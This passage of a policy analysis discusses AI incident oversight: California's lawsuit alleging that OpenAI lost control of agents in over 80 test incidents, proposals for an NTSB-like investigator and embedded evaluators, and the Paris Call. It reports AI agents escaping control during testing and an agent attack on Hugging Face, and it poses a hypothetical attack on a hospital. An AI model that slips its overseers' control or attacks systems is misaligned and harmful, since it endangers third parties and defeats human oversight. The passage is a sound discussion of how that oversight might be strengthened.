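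California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was able to demand information from OpenAI. His office subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, no more than a third. The case has not come to trial, and the two figures may not count incidents in the same way. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

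The lawsuit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to surrender profits and change its practices, and either order could matter far more than the fines.

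Two legal scholars quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify after serious AI incidents. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. Aviation also has an international arrangement that would suit AI. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built it may send their own experts.

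Suppose OpenAI's agents had attacked a hospital in Kenya. Most of the evidence would have been in California, and Kenyan investigators would have had no automatic right to see it. Under a rule like ICAO's, American investigators could have used their legal powers to get the evidence while Kenyan experts took part. Such a rule would not require international inspectors, but the United States would have to create the investigating body and agree to admit foreign experts.

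### The experts' call for evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 more than 100 AI experts and evaluators, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked all frontier AI companies to let outside organisations work inside them and assess the risks. Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026) gives their minimum conditions:

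- The evaluators must be independent and control what they publish.
- Their pay must not depend on what they find.
- They must have as much access as senior employees.
- The company must not retaliate against them.

METR's investigation met some of these conditions. METR was unpaid, so OpenAI could not use money to influence the result, but OpenAI kept the right to redact the report. The investigation also lasted six days, which is too short to learn what a senior employee knows.

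The signatories describe the scheme as a complement to other oversight, which seems right. An evaluator who works inside a company for months could notice problems that a visiting inspector would miss. But the company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, and evaluators who hope to be invited back may soften their criticism. A law could remove the first problem by requiring companies to admit evaluators, and reduce the second by having a regulator choose them.

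### The Paris Call

Some companies accepted a weaker version of outside evaluation on 9 November 2026, when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone were on the list by the next day. Two weeks later, according to allAfrica, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

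In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside testing now could plausibly claim to be keeping this promise.

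Other parts are firmer. Developers must have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare.

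The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on how much risk is acceptable. The signatories see value in sharing information about serious incidents and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with them. The Dutch and French versions include verification among the areas where results are urgent, while the Canadian version omits the word. None of the three versions creates a body to carry out verification.

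Macron's proposal to make market access depend on the Paris Call's principles could give companies a strong reason to sign. But signing is easy, so the condition would achieve little unless companies also had to keep their promises. Somebody would then have to decide when outside testing was "appropriate". The trade restrictions in the chemical weapons treaty are easier to apply because they depend only on whether a country has joined.

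The EU could use a similarly simple test for AI, such as whether an approved evaluator examined a model before its release. The EU would also have to be willing to enforce the rule against Google, whose products millions of Europeans use every day.
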